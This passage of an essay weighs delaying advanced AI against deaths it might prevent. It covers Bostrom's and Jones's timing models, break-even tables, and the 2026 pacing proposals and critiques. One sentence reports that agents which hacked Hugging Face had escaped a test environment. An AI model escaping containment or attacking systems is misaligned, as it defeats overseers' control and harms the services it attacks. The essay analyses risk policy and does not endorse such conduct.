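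Executives at other companies objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected one thought it would be good.

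Amodei rejected the report the same day, but Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and as saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.

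The dispute is poor evidence of what most people at Anthropic believe, since the report and the denial concern partly different claims. It is better evidence that questions about the quality of a surviving civilisation can attract attention without the longtermist argument, because none of the executives appealed to the distant future to explain their concern. If AI systems take over important decisions in the 2030s, people alive now will have to live with the results.

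This helps only some of the longtermists' concerns. The executives argued about the freedom of living humans, the part of lock-in that the near-term argument already covers. They did not ask how good the distant future would be, or what people might owe to the AI systems. Some of the language could make that last question harder to raise. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." A politician who campaigns on that view has little reason to fund research into whether AI systems have interests of their own.

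## If only people alive now count, should advanced AI be delayed?

Advocates who warn that AI may soon kill people alive today must also consider that most of those people will die within decades anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might bring medicine that saves some of them, so delaying it could mean deaths it would have prevented. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, already noted that a person-affecting view favours speed for this reason.

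A longtermist loses much less by waiting. If humanity could last another billion years, a year's delay gives up about a billionth of its future. The bigger concern is that something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Ord's estimate of a 3% existential risk per century from engineered pandemics comes to about 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if advanced AI would end that danger at once, a longtermist should accept a year's delay that cut the existential risk from AI by 0.04 percentage points.

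In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed AI risk against these other dangers and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He added that selfish actors who want to survive should accept an even higher risk.

### A break-even sum

The following sum comes from none of the published models. Suppose that about 0.75% of people die each year, or 60 million out of 8 billion, and that advanced AI would save a fraction *f* of them. A year's delay then costs 0.75 × *f* percent of the people alive. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay pays in lives only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than

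0.75 × *f* percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (*f*) | Lives lost by waiting a year | Cut in risk needed | Years worth waiting if a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 million | 0.075 points | 32 |
| 0.5 | 30 million | 0.375 points | 16 |
| 1 | 60 million | 0.75 points | 10 |

In the last column, the first year of waiting lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, enough to justify the delay for every value of *f*. Each later year lowers the risk by less, until another year loses more lives than it saves. If the risk started at 2%, the first year would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points, and waiting would be justified only in the top row.

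If we count years of life lost instead of deaths, the required cut depends on what the medicine does. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if AI cured their diseases but didn't slow ageing, it might give each of them ten more years. A catastrophe would take about forty years from the average person, so the required cut would fall to a quarter of the figures in the table. If AI stopped ageing, someone who died waiting would lose the same very long life as someone who died in the catastrophe, and the figures wouldn't change. The prospect of very long lives is a strong reason to build advanced AI eventually, but it doesn't make a year's delay easier or harder to justify.

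Delay does more harm if AI would also improve people's lives, because everyone has to wait for the improvement, not only the dying. Suppose AI would make life twice as good without making it longer. A person with forty years left would then have the equivalent of eighty of today's years, and a one-year delay would take away one of them. That adds 1.25 points to the required cut, more than all the deaths in the table add. The effect would be much smaller if people lived for 1,400 years, because a year at the old quality would be a tiny share of their lives.

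Discounting, which gives later years less weight, usually favours waiting. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full weight, so people have less to gain by hurrying. But discounting also makes it more valuable to improve quality of life early, and if the improvement is large enough, discounting favours hurrying instead.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies the question in much more detail. He adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and leaves future generations for later work. He sees launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette.

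He begins with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

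or *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread, because hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. His next model therefore lets people wait. Expected years of life if the launch happens after *t* years are

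E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁.

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, and *p*(*t*) the chance of catastrophe, which falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. The first part of the formula counts the years people live while waiting. The second part multiplies together their chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years they would then expect to live.

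The table shows the best wait for four combinations of risk and progress, as Bostrom adds one complication after another.

| Starting risk, and how fast it falls | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less to people who have many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, by 10% a year | None | None | None | None |
| 20%, by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
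| 50%, by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, by 1% a year | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that long waits are best only when the risk is very high and safety research progresses at an intermediate pace. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement. A particular answer can depend heavily on the assumptions. In the bottom row, discounting alone changes the best wait from none to 29 years.

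One of Bostrom's simplifications greatly shortens the best wait. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from the start. The current rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are young and will die much later. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but much closer to a decade than to 8 months.

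Bostrom also considers *when* to wait. He sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before fully launching it. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. The best plan there would be to skip the five years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before the full launch.

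### Jones's model

Jones, the economist who estimated how much society should spend on AI risk, had earlier asked when it should use a dangerous AI at all. In the simplest version of the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should continue as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption.

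The left side is 10. The right side is about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The right side rises as they grow richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists represent by a number, γ. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a γ of 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start using AI.

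Jones then treats extinction as a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI, and allows AI to halve the death rate as well as speed up growth. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because the enjoyment people get from wealth has a limit. Longer life doesn't lose its value this way in Jones's model. So unless extra money keeps its value unusually well as people get richer, the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

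Jones's calculation also counts people who haven't been born yet. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if it also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. Longtermists may still have reason to wait if they can, because Jones compares using AI with never using it, and waiting may bring the same long lives at a lower risk.

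Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and in the corrected version, some pauses are worthwhile.

### Would the medicine arrive, and who would get it?

The fraction *f* should include only deaths that advanced AI would prevent but existing AI and ordinary medicine would not. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that Bostrom presents a false choice between superintelligence and stagnation, when less autonomous AI could also bring large benefits. If today's models can speed up the search for drugs, delaying their successors would cause fewer deaths. Bostrom accepts a version of this point, since he thinks an anti-ageing treatment developed without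 AGI could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

New treatments also need clinical trials, factories and clinics, but this doesn't necessarily mean that delaying AI would cause fewer deaths. If every cure takes ten years to reach patients, discovering it a year later still means patients get it a year later. But if regulators and hospitals can handle only so many new treatments, faster discovery mainly makes the queue longer, and delaying AI causes fewer deaths. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect human institutions to limit the speed of AI's effects, would presumably choose a low *f*.

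Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's averages assume everyone gets the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did, average life expectancy would barely change. If the medicine reached one dying person in ten, *f* in the break-even sum would be at most 0.1, and the worthwhile wait in the table would be 32 years instead of 10. Unequal access also weakens Bostrom's argument that the poor should want AI sooner because they have less to lose, since they also have less to gain if they can't afford the treatment.

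### Would people agree to the gamble?

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying this year, while an 85-year-old's chance is around 10%. Suppose AI would save both of them, and a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The delay would be well worth it for the 20-year-old but terrible for the 85-year-old. They couldn't each choose when to take the risk, as they could with surgery, because superintelligence would arrive for both at the same time.

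Bostrom recognises this conflict. He argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. He considers but rejects the view that the young have the stronger claim because they haven't yet had a full life. One of his reasons is that old age might be much more pleasant after AI.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants, including happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason against delay, and that one can analyse a patient's options without making the decision for them. His reply answers the point about families better than the point about the world. People alive now want humanity to continue, so someone who counts only their interests still has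 reason to respect that wish.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the person-affecting view behind Bostrom's analysis "deeply sociopathic" and argued that earlier generations who followed it would have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström (2026) reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing advanced AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom says that he doesn't necessarily endorse the person-affecting view, and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

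In a reader's rerun of Bostrom's basic model, a little concern for future generations delayed every launch in the table by at least four years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to wait 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations would wait 11 years and still expect to live another 1,008 years.

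### Does waiting make AI safer?

Bostrom's timing model depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk from AI, and nobody has measured that rate. If waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all, someone who counts only people alive now should want AI either immediately or never.

A badly designed pause could increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. For example, research might move to less careful developers or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI makes a dangerous leap when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again.

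One commenter replied that most items on the list describe failed pauses, so they aren't arguments against a successful one. That's true, but a government has to decide whether to pause before it knows if the pause will succeed. It can also gain some safety by spending money, as Jones assumes in the later work on spending, without making anyone wait for medicine.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

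On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories are therefore asking for the ability to delay AI, which could be worth having even for someone who thinks a delay today would lead to too many deaths.

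Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* notes that the letter is one sentence long. It doesn't mention future generations or the people who might die during a delay. Some of its supporters gave reasons elsewhere. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Sam Altman later said society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

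Amodei gives much more weight to the harm of waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wanted AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He instead proposes a law requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Other uses, such as in hospitals, would still be allowed during the wait, so patients would lose time mainly because the next model would arrive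 later.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay resembles the kind of pause Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which a leading developer uses up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, which also means it can't last long.

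The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group also estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would postpone that automation by about four weeks if the company continued it.

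The last column below applies the break-even calculation to these estimates, assuming that medical progress is delayed by the same amount. The ten-year slowdown is only an illustration.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Cut in risk needed if AI would prevent every death |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 0.004–0.006 points |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 0.06 points |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.2–0.3 points |
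| Ten-year slowdown | 10 years | About 7.5 points |

If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the 60–90-day wait has to remove only 2 or 3 percent of that risk to be worthwhile. Even Bostrom's basic model, with its high death rate, supports a longer delay when the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, though it supports no delay when the risk is 5%.

Lifland wants a much longer delay. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. His stated goal is to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. To pass the test in the table, a ten-year delay must reduce the risk by 7.5 percentage points. That would be impossible if the risk were only 5%, but the delay would pass easily if the risk were 50% and research could bring it down to 10%.

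Lifland and Amodei can therefore reach different conclusions without disagreeing about future generations. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small without stopping development, and Lifland doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

Amodei's hopes for medicine also imply that delaying AI would lead to many deaths. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, each month of delay would mean about 2.5 million more deaths, and would be justified only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.03 percentage points.
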